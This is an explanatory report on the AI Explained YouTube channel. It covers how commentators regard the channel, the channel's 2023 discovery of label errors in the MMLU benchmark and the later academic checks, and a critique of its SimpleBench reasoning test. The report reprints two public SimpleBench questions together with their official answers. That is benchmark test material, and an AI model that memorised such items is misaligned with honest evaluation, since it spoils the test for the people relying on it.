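# AI Explained: how the YouTube channel is regarded and criticised by AI commentators and researchers

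## What is AI Explained, and how does it compare with other AI commentary?

AI Explained is a YouTube channel about frontier AI models, the most capable systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have at a given time. Its British presenter goes by Philip, and his author page at the online magazine Big Think is titled *Philip L*. In a typical video, which lasts about twenty minutes, he takes a new model or a few days of news, works through the documents that the company published, and compares the model's test scores with those of its rivals. He also wrote his own test, SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

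The channel was active by 2023, when Philip presented SmartGPT, his method of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 to give better answers. The podcast edition came later, and the earliest episode in MyPodcastData's episode index, *AI Explained Official Podcast*, dates from 28 October 2024 and covers a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The podcast has since passed sixty episodes, usually with the same titles as the videos.

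AI Explained also has several smaller products. The newsletter, Signal to Noise, is free with paid options and comes out infrequently. Its *Archive* shows twelve issues between June 2024 and February 2026. AI Insiders, the paid tier on the membership site Patreon, costs $9. Philip's author biography on Big Think describes it as a community of more than 1,000 professionals across 30 industries, though authors usually supply such biographies themselves. Philip also promotes LM Council, an app with free and paid versions.

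Philip calls his coverage "hype-free" in the blurb for the *AI Explained Official Podcast*, and he uses the same word to advertise his newsletter. He seems to mean that he doesn't exaggerate about particular models or headlines. He does take the view that machines will overtake people, since the same blurb describes his subject as "the biggest news of the century - the arrival of smarter-than-human AI".

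Published subscriber counts differ, partly because they come from different months. The tracking site SocialPruf counted 423,000 subscribers in May 2026. Summify's *AI Explained*, a page that lists videos up to 10 November 2026, gives 458,000. Views are probably a better guide to how many people watch. SocialPruf counted 3.11 million views over the twelve months to May 2026 across 33 videos, or about 94,000 per video. The most watched video, on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that generates playable worlds, had 200,000.

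### Benchmarks, and why people argue about them

Much of the channel's argument is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score and compare AI models. A person or program marks each model's answers against an official key, and the score is usually a percentage. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take a lead of two or three points as proof that one model is better.

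That inference can go wrong at every step. The official answers may contain mistakes, called label errors. If three answers in a hundred are wrong, a two-point lead near the top of the scale may mean nothing. The questions may have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination, so that the model reproduces an answer it would not have worked out. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how long it can spend on each answer. Even a test without these faults can measure something narrower than its name suggests. A model may do very well on short, tidy programming puzzles but do badly on a real company's code. Companies also choose which scores to announce, so a commentator who only repeats the announcement passes on a selective picture.

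Philip has also questioned benchmarks himself. In February 2026, reviewing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, he asked whether the release marked "the downfall of benchmarks in general", and linked a note by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, on the limits of its own method. He announced a new SimpleBench record in the same video. Four days earlier, he had raised the opposite worry in his newsletter, that benchmarks underestimate how far AI can go. In March he discussed the "quirky scoring metrics" of ARC-AGI-3, a new and extremely hard reasoning test.

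### Beside other commentators

Philip presents himself mainly as someone who reads the original documents. When Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's own report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos in April 2026, he offered more than thirty highlights from "reading the paper in full, old-school, no AI summary". In June, AI Explained's podcast site introduced an episode on Claude Fable 5 with the same claim about 319 pages, read in a day. Outsiders can't verify how he did the reading, but viewers can check what he says about Mythos because his notes to that video link to the system card, Anthropic's separate report on alignment risk and its technical account of the security flaws the model found.

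The closest match in print is probably Import AI, Jack Clark's weekly newsletter. *Who I Follow*, a spring 2026 guide to AI sources by a newsletter writer who spends several hours a day on the subject, praises Clark for picking a few papers or topics a week and covering them in depth. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models are the subject of many of Philip's videos. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relies more on long interviews than on papers, and *Who I Follow* credits him with extensive preparation and excellent guests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, tries to cover everything, and the guide's author would keep him if forced to follow only one person.

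Philip differs most from these three in doing his own testing. Besides running SimpleBench, he refers to private tests of new models, and his review of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included a game made with the model. Admirers recommend Patel for his interviews and Mowshowitz for his analysis, and do not mention tests. Testing is less unusual on YouTube. Aaron Miller's list of AI channels for his students (Miller, 2026, in *Daily Newsletter*) also includes GosuCoder, a veteran engineer who benchmarks coding agents, and AIchievable, which compares models for text, images and video and which Miller calls "a bit hypey". A commentator who runs his own benchmark knows from experience how such tests fail, but he also has a stake in one of them.

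Mowshowitz publishes far more than Philip does. He posted eleven times in the first half of April 2026, about 97,000 words by the count in *Who I Follow*. Philip's podcast feed for the same fortnight has one 28-minute episode, on Mythos, which is about 4,200 words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. His 33 videos over a year average one every eleven days, though they cluster around releases, with two on consecutive days in November 2025 and four that December. The guide advises readers to skim Mowshowitz for the interesting parts. Viewers of AI Explained depend on Philip to make that selection for them.

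AI Explained most resembles other YouTube channels in how it titles its videos. Clark numbers his issues, and Mowshowitz called a weekly round-up "AI #163: Mythos Quest". Philip has used titles as plain as "Gemini 3 Pro: Breakdown", but also "GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried". His channel is still one of the more sober YouTube channels on Miller's list, which also includes bycloud, who explains research with memes, and Fireship, which offers funny, quick takes on technology news. The YouTube channels Two Minute Papers, Matthew Berman and Wes Roth also cover AI, but neither that list nor *Who I Follow* includes them, so they cannot be compared in the same way.

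### Who recommends it

The most significant recommendation comes from AISafety.com, a directory for people who want to learn about or work on the risks of advanced AI. Robertson and Elverlin (2025) announced its media list that March in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, and called the entries "our top recommended sources". The March 2026 version, *Media channels*, includes AI Explained and credits it with "explanations and analysis of important research and events". The approval is not very selective, since the list has dozens of entries and gives each one a sentence or two.

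Miller's list is warmer, with praise for the channel's "depth and nuance" and a description of it as "one of the best channels for understanding what new AI capabilities actually mean". Miller says that Claude, Anthropic's model, picked out the AI channels from his subscriptions, so Claude may also have written some of the wording. Miller had subscribed to the channel himself, though, and he thought the list good enough to give to students. Derrek Young, in a personal list for 2026, singles out the channel's emphasis on benchmarks and model capabilities.

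None of these is an endorsement by a named researcher at a leading lab. Philip advertises that his newsletter has readers at OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind, which may well be true, but people in an industry read many things they would not recommend. *Who I Follow* omits the channel. It lists ten favourites and 28 other sources, nearly all newsletters, websites, X accounts or podcasts. None is a YouTube news channel, so the omission probably reflects a preference for reading more than a judgement on Philip.

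### News analysis or safety advocacy?

People in the campaign to reduce AI risk do not generally seem to consider AI Explained part of it, even though the channel often reports on dangerous capabilities.

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to list and rank AI safety video makers. It estimates how much useful attention a donor's dollar buys. For each channel, Abramovitch and Chen multiplied views by video length and by the share of a video that people watch, which they assumed was 33 per cent where the creator had not supplied a figure. They multiplied the result by three quality scores and divided by cost. The scores rated how influential the audience is, how well the videos convey their message, and how closely that message matches what the evaluator wants said. The last score runs from 1 for a full match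 to −1 for the exact opposite.

The ranking covered ten outlets, including Robert Miles, Rational Animations, Doom Debates and AI in Context, the channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It did not include AI Explained. Readers proposed several additions in the long discussion under the post, but nobody proposed AI Explained.

The channel's size cannot be the reason. Philip's podcast episodes from February to May 2026 averaged about 21 minutes. With that length and SocialPruf's figure of 3.11 million views, the study's formula gives about 21 million viewer-minutes for one year of AI Explained, before the adjustments for quality. Miles, whom everyone in Abramovitch's informal survey of about fifty people named first, reported 46 million viewer-minutes for his own channel over roughly a decade.

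The study's purpose explains more of AI Explained's absence. Chen wrote in his introduction for Manifund, a funding platform, that he wanted better estimates of the impact of work it pays for, and a channel with its own income has little need of such donors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the list included The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast with substantial sponsorship. The reasons for excluding Patel are more revealing. Chen wanted to include him because his audience is influential, but Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes were about safety and no one Abramovitch surveyed had named him as an AI safety YouTuber. AI Explained would plausibly fail the same test, although neither Chen nor Abramovitch has said so.

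AI Explained is also missing from *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?* (2025), compiled by Chana Messinger, who works on AI in Context, though she warns that her list of YouTubers is incomplete. Her employer, 80,000 Hours, evidently thinks Philip's viewers are worth reaching, since his notes to two videos in April 2026 carry a dedicated 80,000 Hours link. Michaël Trazzi, whose own channels were among the ten, replied to the ranking in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, arguing that if the aim is to make people act, videos should get credit for the action that follows. His model was Siliconversations, a small channel whose video urging viewers to write to their representatives produced more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. AI Explained would get little credit by that measure, because the notes under Philip's videos mostly invite people to try his app, join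 AI Insiders or read the newsletter.

AISafety.com's listing of the channel fits with all this, since the list is meant to help people stay informed and also includes Import AI, ChinaTalk's coverage of China, and Patel. AISafety.com describes Lethal Intelligence, another YouTube channel on the list, as raising awareness of "the lethal dangers of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Its entry for AI Explained refers to the latest developments and does not mention safety.

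## Was AI Explained right about errors in a leading AI benchmark?

Yes, and the errors were more common than Philip thought. In August 2023 he and Josh Stapleton, a machine learning engineer then working on a master's at Imperial College London, released *SmartGPT*, a video about mistakes in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from college chemistry to professional law, and was then probably the best-known test of language models. OpenAI had featured it on the first page of its technical report on GPT-4, which scored 86.4 per cent. Academics who later checked thousands of the questions estimated that about one in fifteen was faulty.

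### How SmartGPT worked

Philip and Stapleton set out to show that GPT-4 could beat OpenAI's figure with better prompts, not to find mistakes. Philip had introduced his method, SmartGPT, in an earlier video, *GPT 4 is Smarter than You Think*. He first told GPT-4 to work out the answer step by step. He then ran the same prompt several times, usually three, because a language model's output is partly random and it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Next he asked GPT-4 to act as a "researcher" and look for flaws in the answers. Finally he asked it to act as a "resolver", choosing the best answer and improving it.

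The early tests were small but promising. On 25 formal logic questions from MMLU, GPT-4 scored 68 per cent when Philip simply asked the question, about 75 per cent with a step-by-step prompt and 84 per cent with the whole procedure, a gain of four questions over simply asking. On 15 college mathematics questions, the score rose from six to nine. Philip reasoned that such a system might remove half of GPT-4's errors and raise its score on the whole exam to about 93 per cent. This was a lot to infer from a few dozen questions, especially as the mathematics errors had fallen by only a third.

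For the larger test in August, Stapleton wrote software that could put thousands of questions to the models at once. The pair dropped the researcher and resolver steps, because someone would have had to dig each final answer out of pages of text, and the run would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. They kept two simpler ideas:

- **Worked examples.** Testers normally show a model five sample questions with one-letter answers, then expect a letter straight away. For 21 subjects that seemed to need more thought, Philip and Stapleton supplied samples with full working, so that the model would reason before it answered.
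- **Majority vote.** They collected nine answers to every question and took the most common one.

GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, answered all 14,042 questions, and its score rose from 70 to 73.7 per cent. GPT-4 answered a representative sample of 2,850. Philip says in the video that it scored 88.4 per cent, although the title gives 89.0. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.2 points either way, so the two-point lead over OpenAI's figure was probably not luck. But the comparison was loose, because OpenAI had not used majority voting and Philip acknowledged that he was testing a newer version of GPT-4. He called the record unofficial.

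### The faulty questions

Philip and Stapleton found the mistakes because they marked the answers by hand. One business ethics question consisted of a fragment about "demand reduction", followed by options such as "1, 3, 4" and "2, 3, 4". A marking program that looks for a letter would have marked any other reply wrong. Philip read the replies, saw that the question made no sense, and found the original, which had four numbered statements that MMLU had left out. He found missing context in 13 of the 100 business ethics questions.

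He then spent weeks checking other answers that the exam had marked wrong. Philip replayed many of his examples that December in *Phi-2, Imagen-2, Optimus-Gen-2* (2023), including a virology question that asks how many human polyomaviruses are known. The options are 100, 1, 10 and unknown. The question comes from an Oxford University Press quiz, where the correct answer is 10. MMLU's official answer is 100. (Philip found that the real number was about 14 by 2023, so even the quiz was out of date.)

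Some questions had other faults. Two philosophy questions refer to an argument by Peter Singer without saying which one. A public relations question about what an attitude becomes when someone communicates it has the options "an opinion", "a belief", "a behaviour" and "a point of view". Philip spent about three hours on a question about the main cause of death in young children and found that reputable sources disagreed.

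He also found a wrong answer among the five sample questions that testers show to models before the college chemistry section, and concluded that every published result in that subject was compromised. That seems too strong, since the other four samples might be fine and he gave no measurement of how much the wrong answer affected scores.

Philip reported at least 80 errors and thought there were probably hundreds, enough to change a model's score by up to two per cent. His method would have undercounted them, because he mostly followed up answers that didn't match the official key. He would tend to miss a faulty question when the model's answer matched the key.

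### "Almost all datasets" have errors

The finding soon spread to a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, where one commenter was unimpressed, replying that almost all datasets have label errors and that people had published similar findings about nearly every major one. The commenter put the usual rate at roughly 10 per cent for four-option language tests written by paid online workers, and guessed 1 to 2 per cent for MMLU. Others answered that even a small error rate matters once models get close to full marks. Commenters also disagreed about whether such errors made MMLU "broken", since a test can have flaws and still be useful.

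The commenter was right that the problem was widespread. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* had estimated that an average of 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten of the most used datasets for images, text and audio. For ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, the figure was 6 per cent. Still, errors in other tests are a poor reason to ignore errors in MMLU, and nobody in the exchange had properly measured its error rate.

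Philip reports a warmer reception elsewhere. He writes on the website for his test, *Simple Bench*, that he "first exposed the numerous errors in the MMLU" and that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was among those who celebrated it. The only evidence for Karpathy's praise is Philip's own statement. Philip quotes Karpathy in the first SmartGPT video, but the quotation is about step-by-step prompting and predates the discovery of the errors.

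### The academic check

The first large study of MMLU's errors came ten months after the video. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Redux from 100 random questions in each of 30 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 3,000 by hand. For each question, the experts asked whether the wording and then the options were clear, then whether there was exactly one right answer, and finally whether it matched the official one. They looked up the original source wherever they could find it.

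Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions and a wrong official answer in 33 of those. For example, when asked the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, the source's answer is to rebuild medical infrastructure and train staff, but MMLU's is to send European and American army teams into West Africa. More than a fifth of the questions in college chemistry and logical fallacies were faulty, and more than a tenth in business ethics. Philip had named virology and college chemistry as two of the worst sections, and his figure of 13 faulty questions in 100 for business ethics fits the experts' result well.

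Gema and colleagues published an enlarged version in 2025 at NAACL, a leading conference on language technology. It covers 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects and estimates that 6.49 per cent of the whole exam is faulty, or about 900 of the 14,042 questions used to test models. In five subjects, three people marked the same questions, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on whether a question had any error was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology, so the 57 per cent figure is less certain than it looks.

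The estimate is at least three times the forum commenter's guess and well above Philip's "up to two per cent". Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Gema and colleagues counted unclear questions as well as wrong answers, and someone who talks about label errors may mean only wrong answers. In virology, though, wrong answers made up more than half of the faults.

The published paper cites Philip and Stapleton for having highlighted the errors, alongside Daniel Erenrich, who found errors independently in 2023. Gema and colleagues add that no one had yet studied the errors systematically. That is fair, because Philip had collected examples from questions that caught his attention, which cannot give a reliable error rate. The paper's original text mentioned neither Philip nor Erenrich, and a revision dated 7 June 2024 added both citations. Because the paper names both men together,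 it doesn't settle Philip's claim to have been first.

### How much did the errors matter?

If a share *e* of the questions has a wrong official answer, a model that knows everything scores about 1 − *e*, because it is marked wrong on those questions. If the error rate were 1 or 2 per cent, as the commenter guessed, that model would score 98 or 99 per cent, and the errors would make little difference to models scoring in the eighties. With an error rate of 6.49 per cent, it would score about 93.5 per cent.

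In practice the limit is a little higher, because a model's answer sometimes matches a faulty answer key. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on the 100 virology questions and 91 per cent on the 43 sound ones. It therefore got about 39 of the sound questions right, and the other 17 marks came from the 57 faulty questions, a rate of 30 per cent. Across the whole exam, a model that got every sound question right and matched the key on 30 per cent of the faulty ones would score about 95.5 per cent.

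In the August video, Philip expected a model to pass 95 per cent easily in 2024, and he noted that some people regarded that score as a sign of human-level AI. These figures cast doubt on his prediction, because they put 95 per cent close to the highest score a model could get by answering correctly. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the exam's mistakes.

Gema and colleagues saw possible evidence that models had already memorised answers, because in professional law and formal logic the models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The law results have another possible explanation. The main fault in the law questions is that they don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will often give the expected answer without having seen the question before.

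It is harder to say whether the errors changed which model came top. If every model loses a mark on a bad question, their order stays the same. Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank within single subjects after they removed the faulty questions, and in virology one of Meta's Llama models rose from sixteenth to first. But virology had only 43 sound questions left. In the 2024 version, all ten models in the comparison got between 36 and 40 of them right, so one or two answers could move a model several places.

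One of their other examples can't be right as printed. They say GPT-4 scored 0.91 on the full set of human sexuality questions but 0.43 on those without errors. Both figures could be correct only if at least 84 per cent of the questions in that subject were faulty, far more than in virology, the worst subject in the exam.

Calling MMLU "broken" was too strong in general but reasonable given how companies were using it by late 2023. Philip himself said that an error rate of 1 to 3 per cent hardly mattered when models scored 25 or 30 per cent, which is about what guessing achieves. It mattered once people ranked models by tenths of a point, as they did on public leaderboards of open models. MMLU scores could still show that GPT-4 knew far more than GPT-3, but not that a model with 90.1 per cent was better than one with 90.0.

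Someone on the forum had suggested using a language model to flag suspicious questions for people to check. Gema and colleagues tried this, with poor results. Their best system, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus given reference passages, identified about 84 per cent of the faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones.

Sang Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describes a way to detect ambiguous questions, wrong answers and marking faults at scale. Stanford University (2025) reports that Truong and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo want to work with benchmark makers to correct or remove bad questions. In one of their examples, a marking program expected "$5" and rejected "5 dollars". Philip had complained about much the same weakness in automatic marking.

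Newer exams have had similar trouble despite far more expert help. More than 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many fields. Researchers at the science lab FutureHouse judged that about 30 per cent of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, as Gabor recounts in *Every Benchmark is Broken*.

### What Philip has said about benchmarks since

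Philip soon repeated his criticism of MMLU. In December 2023 Microsoft announced that a new way of prompting had raised GPT-4's score on the exam to 90.1 per cent, and in *Phi-2, Imagen-2, Optimus-Gen-2* he said he was "frankly shocked" that people still used it for such fine comparisons. In the same video he looked into whether contamination explained the results of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and was "fairly convinced" by the lead researcher's evidence that it did not.

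By July 2024 his criticism had moved from wrong answers to what the tests measure. OpenAI had advertised its small model GPT-4o mini with an MMLU score, and called MMLU a test of "textual intelligence and reasoning". Philip replied in *GPT-4o Mini Arrives In Global IT Outage* that MMLU was closer to a flawed test of memory. He also argued that training a model to do well on published tests often makes it worse at other things, such as common sense.

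His main example was a question about which sizes of chicken nugget box a man cannot buy if he wants exactly 40 nuggets. It looks like ordinary arithmetic until the end, which adds that the man has no way to pay and is in a coma. GPT-4o mini did the division and did not account for the coma. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which had lower benchmark scores, both accounted for it.

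This shows that a model with better scores can still make a sillier mistake. It is weak evidence that training for benchmarks caused the mistake, because Philip compared three companies' models, which differ in many other ways. Another question in the same video gave the opposite result. It asked how many vegetables stay on a plate after someone turns it upside down and shakes it, and Philip acknowledged that only GPT-4o mini answered correctly. He was already preparing a test of such questions, which became SimpleBench.

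In February 2026, he asked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "the downfall of benchmarks in general". This was a much broader doubt than the one he had raised in 2023. Experts can correct a wrong answer about polyomaviruses, and they have now checked the official answers to 5,700 MMLU questions. But correcting an answer key doesn't show whether a model with a high score will do well at the work people want it to do.

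## Does SimpleBench measure what it claims to measure?

SimpleBench exposes a real weakness in language models, but a narrower one than its presentation suggests, and its comparison with people is too rough to show which is better when scores are close. Philip built the test after finding the errors in MMLU. Its questions need no specialist knowledge, so a model can't get far by recalling facts. The test's website is titled *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. That claim was clearly true in 2024, but by September 2026 two models had scored above the human average.

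### How the test works

The test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17 per cent. The SimpleBench team says some questions are about space and time, some are about social situations, and some test "linguistic adversarial robustness (or trick questions)". Trick questions distract from the detail that determines the answer. Philip has published ten questions and keeps the rest private to prevent contamination.

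Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes the testing procedure on its page *SimpleBench*. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average of the five runs. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert at reasoning and that "you always pick the most realistic answer". It also tells the model to think step by step, except for OpenAI's o-series models, which already reason before answering.

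In one of the public questions, Agatha stacks five cold, fresh ham sandwiches, without sauce or condiments, in Room A. She duct-tapes the bottom of her walking stick to the top of the highest sandwich, then carries the stick into Room B. How many whole sandwiches are now in each room?

The tape holds only the top slice of bread. Nothing holds that slice to the ham, which is why the question includes the lack of sauce. When Agatha lifts the stick, only the slice comes with it. Room A therefore has four whole sandwiches and Room B has none. Someone who subtracts one from five will assume a whole sandwich moved to Room B.

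That mistake is not among the options in the version of the question printed in *A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench* (Sane and McLean, 2024). Two of the six options are identical, and both put four sandwiches in Room B and one in Room A, the wrong way round. A model that makes the expected mistake will therefore find no matching option, which may lead it to recheck its reasoning. Sane and McLean, of Collins Aerospace, report that OpenAI's models identified an inconsistency in the options and Anthropic's did not. The official answer is still right, but Philip had criticised this kind of slip in MMLU, and it appears in one of the few SimpleBench questions that outsiders can read.

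### From 42 per cent to 87

Philip announced the test's technical report in late 2024, in the Signal to Noise issue *OpenAI Fights 'Simple' with 'Simple' + Contradictory Leaks + Dev Day*. People had averaged 83.7 per cent, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, had managed half that. The record has since risen quickly:

| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
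| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 62.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | *Human baseline* | *83.7%* |

The first three scores come from the SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025. The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko, who follows changes at the top of AI leaderboards, recorded Claude Fable 5 overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro. The September score is less certain because it comes from a copy of the leaderboard, *SimpleBench* (2026), made on 8 September by the browser company Tabbit, which warns that it could not recheck the original. Tabbit also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 per cent and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra at 83.6 per cent, a tenth of a point below the human score.

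At the bottom of the 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o mini scored 10.7 per cent. Random guessing would probably have done better, since it averages about 17 per cent on questions with six options. To score below that, a model has to choose the tempting wrong answers more often than it would by chance. Low scores on SimpleBench therefore show that a model is drawn to those answers, and they may understate how much it understands.

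### Nine people

The human baseline is the weakest part of the test. Nine native English speakers with at least school-level mathematics each answered 25 random questions. The SimpleBench team call this a "small sample", and Epoch AI describes the baseline as provisional. Philip was less careful in the 2024 newsletter, where he wrote of human performance "on the full Simple Bench", although no participant took the full test.

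If the 213 questions are a sample of all the questions of this kind that Philip might have written, the standard error of a model's score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion of questions it got right and *n* is the number of questions. For Claude Fable 5, which got 81.9% right, the standard error is 2.6 points. The model scored 1.8 points below people, a difference of about four questions and less than one standard error.

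The human figure is uncertain too. Nine people answering 25 questions each produced 225 answers, and the same formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The combined standard error for the gap between Fable 5 and people is about 3.6 points. That is probably too low, because people differ in ability and a group of nine could easily include too many careful or careless readers. Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead is also within this margin. Nobody can tell from these figures when models caught up with people, or be sure that they have moved ahead.

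The 2024 gap, by contrast, was 42 points, about ten times its standard error, and no plausible group of nine people would have closed it.

Other estimates of human ability would shift the date when models overtook people by many months. Philip said on an earlier version of the site that English-speaking people "can score 90%+", including "smart highschoolers". He may have meant that good participants reach 90, not that the average person does, but a reader could easily take 90 as the baseline. Kirgis (2026), who works on the reliability of AI agents, says in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that advanced high-school students get about 75 per cent, but does not say where the figure comes from. Gemini 3 Pro passed 75 per cent in November 2025, while even Fable 5.1 had not passed 90.

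Having so few participants causes another problem. They gave 225 answers to 213 questions, an average of about one per question, and got roughly 37 wrong. Some of those mistakes were surely careless, but some might point to an ambiguous question or a bad official answer, and one person's reply can't show which. If eight out of ten people had rejected a question's official answer, Philip would know to look at it again. He says that PhDs from several fields vetted the questions, which should have caught some faults but doesn't replace seeing how ordinary readers understand them.

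This is a common weakness. *BrainBench* (2026), a similar set of 100 brainteasers, describes its questions as "trivially easy for humans" but has no formal human baseline, whereas Philip at least asked some people to take SimpleBench. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* re-examines a different language test and concludes that earlier work had overestimated people and underestimated the models.

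### Reasoning, or careful reading?

A model may fail a trick question because it reasons badly, overlooks a detail, or applies a different standard from the author's for what counts as a sensible answer. SimpleBench marks all of these failures the same way.

In another public question, Peter needs CPR from his best friend Paul, the only person around. Their last text exchange was about a time in childhood when Paul verbally attacked Peter over his expensive Pokémon collection, and Paul stores all his texts in the cloud permanently. The options for whether Paul will help are "probably not", "definitely", "half-heartedly", "not", "pretend to" and "ponder deeply over whether to".

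The official answer is "definitely", because almost anyone would try to save a friend's life, and the old quarrel and the cloud storage are distractions. Taken literally, "definitely" is too strong, since Paul might panic or not know how to perform CPR. A cautious person would choose "probably", which isn't available. "Definitely" is still the best of the six options, and the instruction to pick the most realistic answer makes it easier to defend. But to choose it, a model has to guess how the author expects readers to treat an overstatement. The sandwich question depends much less on such a guess, because its answer follows from what the tape is holding.

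A model can also get the CPR question right without working out anything about Paul. Sane and McLean found that Anthropic's Claude models did very well on it, while GPT-4o sometimes overanalysed the irrelevant details. They suggest that Claude's training may have emphasised safety. If so, Claude might choose "definitely" because it was trained to favour helping people in an emergency.

Researchers have found that a test's format can make models look weaker than they are. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) examines SIQA, a test of common sense about social situations on which strong models seemed to do 30 per cent worse than people. In the usual procedure, models considered each answer separately. When they could see all the options together, as people do, their scores rose by up to 24 per cent and most of the gap disappeared. SimpleBench avoids this fault because it shows models all six options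 at once, but the SIQA result is a good reason to be careful about inferring from a low score that models lack social understanding.

Some evidence suggests that SimpleBench measures something that standard tests miss and that models do not automatically gain as they get better at mathematics. OpenAI designed o3-mini to be strong in mathematics, science and coding, yet it scored 22.8 per cent, slightly less than Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 1.5 points when it had time to think before answering, whereas extra thinking usually helps much more on hard mathematics.

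The team's explanation for this is less convincing. They suggest that GPT-4o did surprisingly badly because OpenAI had optimised it for coding and mathematics at the expense of "holistic reasoning". GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent, below the 25.1 per cent of the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-5, which OpenAI also promoted for coding and mathematics, scored 56.7 per cent at its high setting, so any such trade-off did not prevent a later model from scoring much higher.

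Noticing the decisive detail is a useful ability, and people who ask chatbots for help do include irrelevant facts, but they don't usually arrange them to mislead. A high score on SimpleBench is decent evidence that a model can handle short written puzzles with a hidden catch. It is much weaker evidence that the model could plan a house move or calm an angry customer, which also require everyday reasoning.

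The SimpleBench leaderboard would be more useful if it showed which questions each model fails, but it gives only a combined score. *BrainBench* sorts its questions into 20 categories, each aimed at a particular kind of mistake. The best model scored 80.3 per cent overall, while the hardest categories averaged 40 per cent across the models tested. Performance on SimpleBench could be just as uneven without the combined score showing it.

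### Can a better prompt raise the score?

If a few extra instructions could raise a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent, the low score would show only that the prompt was poor. The SimpleBench team tried a prompt engineered for the test and reported "slight improvements". They concluded that the models had "fundamental limitations", but their failure to find a good prompt does not show that none exists.

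Sane and McLean built a more elaborate system, which made GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reason one step at a time. After each step, it prompted the model to look for bad assumptions or violations of physical laws and revise the step if it found any. The system then compared whole chains of reasoning and could start again with a different assumption. Sane and McLean report that the older models scored about the same as their successors, o1-preview and Claude 3.5.

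This is promising but weak evidence. Sane and McLean had only the ten public questions and ran each five times, giving 50 trials per result. They warn of "high variability", and the true uncertainty is greater than 50 trials would suggest, because repeating a question provides less information than asking a new one. With ten questions and a score near 50 per cent, the standard error could be as large as 16 points. They also give their overall scores only in graphs.

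Their second way of scoring makes small differences look larger by multiplying a middling average by 0.75 and a high one by 1.5. A model scores 0.45 on a question it gets right three times out of five and 1.2 on one it gets right four times, so one lucky answer can more than double its score on a question.

Their prompts also told the models to consider environmental and real-world factors that might affect the solution, which is good advice for someone who already suspects a trick. The official prompt contains a milder hint, asking for the most realistic answer. Epoch AI says the prompt is meant to bring out a model's best performance, which is a reasonable aim for a test. But people rarely include such a reminder in ordinary requests, so a model may fall for traps more often in daily use than it does on the benchmark.

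In the early 2025 AI Explained episode *OpenAI Backtracks on Superintelligence + Altman Brings His Timeline Forward*, Philip invited the public to look for a better prompt. Weights & Biases, a developer-tools company and sponsor of the channel, gave the rules in *Welcome AI Explained fans*. Entrants could use only the models named in the starter code, and the target was 20 out of 20. If nobody reached it, the contest would end on 31 January 2025. Neither Philip nor the company seems to have published the results, so the contest isn't evidence for either side of the argument.

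The steady rise in scores has made the dispute largely outdated. Claude Fable 5 roughly doubled o1-preview's score, and no prompt the team tested on the older models came close to that result. The limitations were real in those models but not fundamental to language models.

### Who can check the results?

Keeping the questions private helps protect SimpleBench from the contamination that Philip worried about in other benchmarks. The protection is incomplete because testing a closed model means sending the questions, though not the official answers, to its maker's servers. But a company that trains on public web pages won't pick up the whole test by accident.

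Because 203 of SimpleBench's questions are private, outsiders have to trust Philip that the official answers are correct. Gema and colleagues could estimate MMLU's error rate because anyone can download MMLU, but nobody can do the same for the private SimpleBench questions without Philip's help. If 5 per cent of their official answers were wrong, the leaderboard would look much as it does now.

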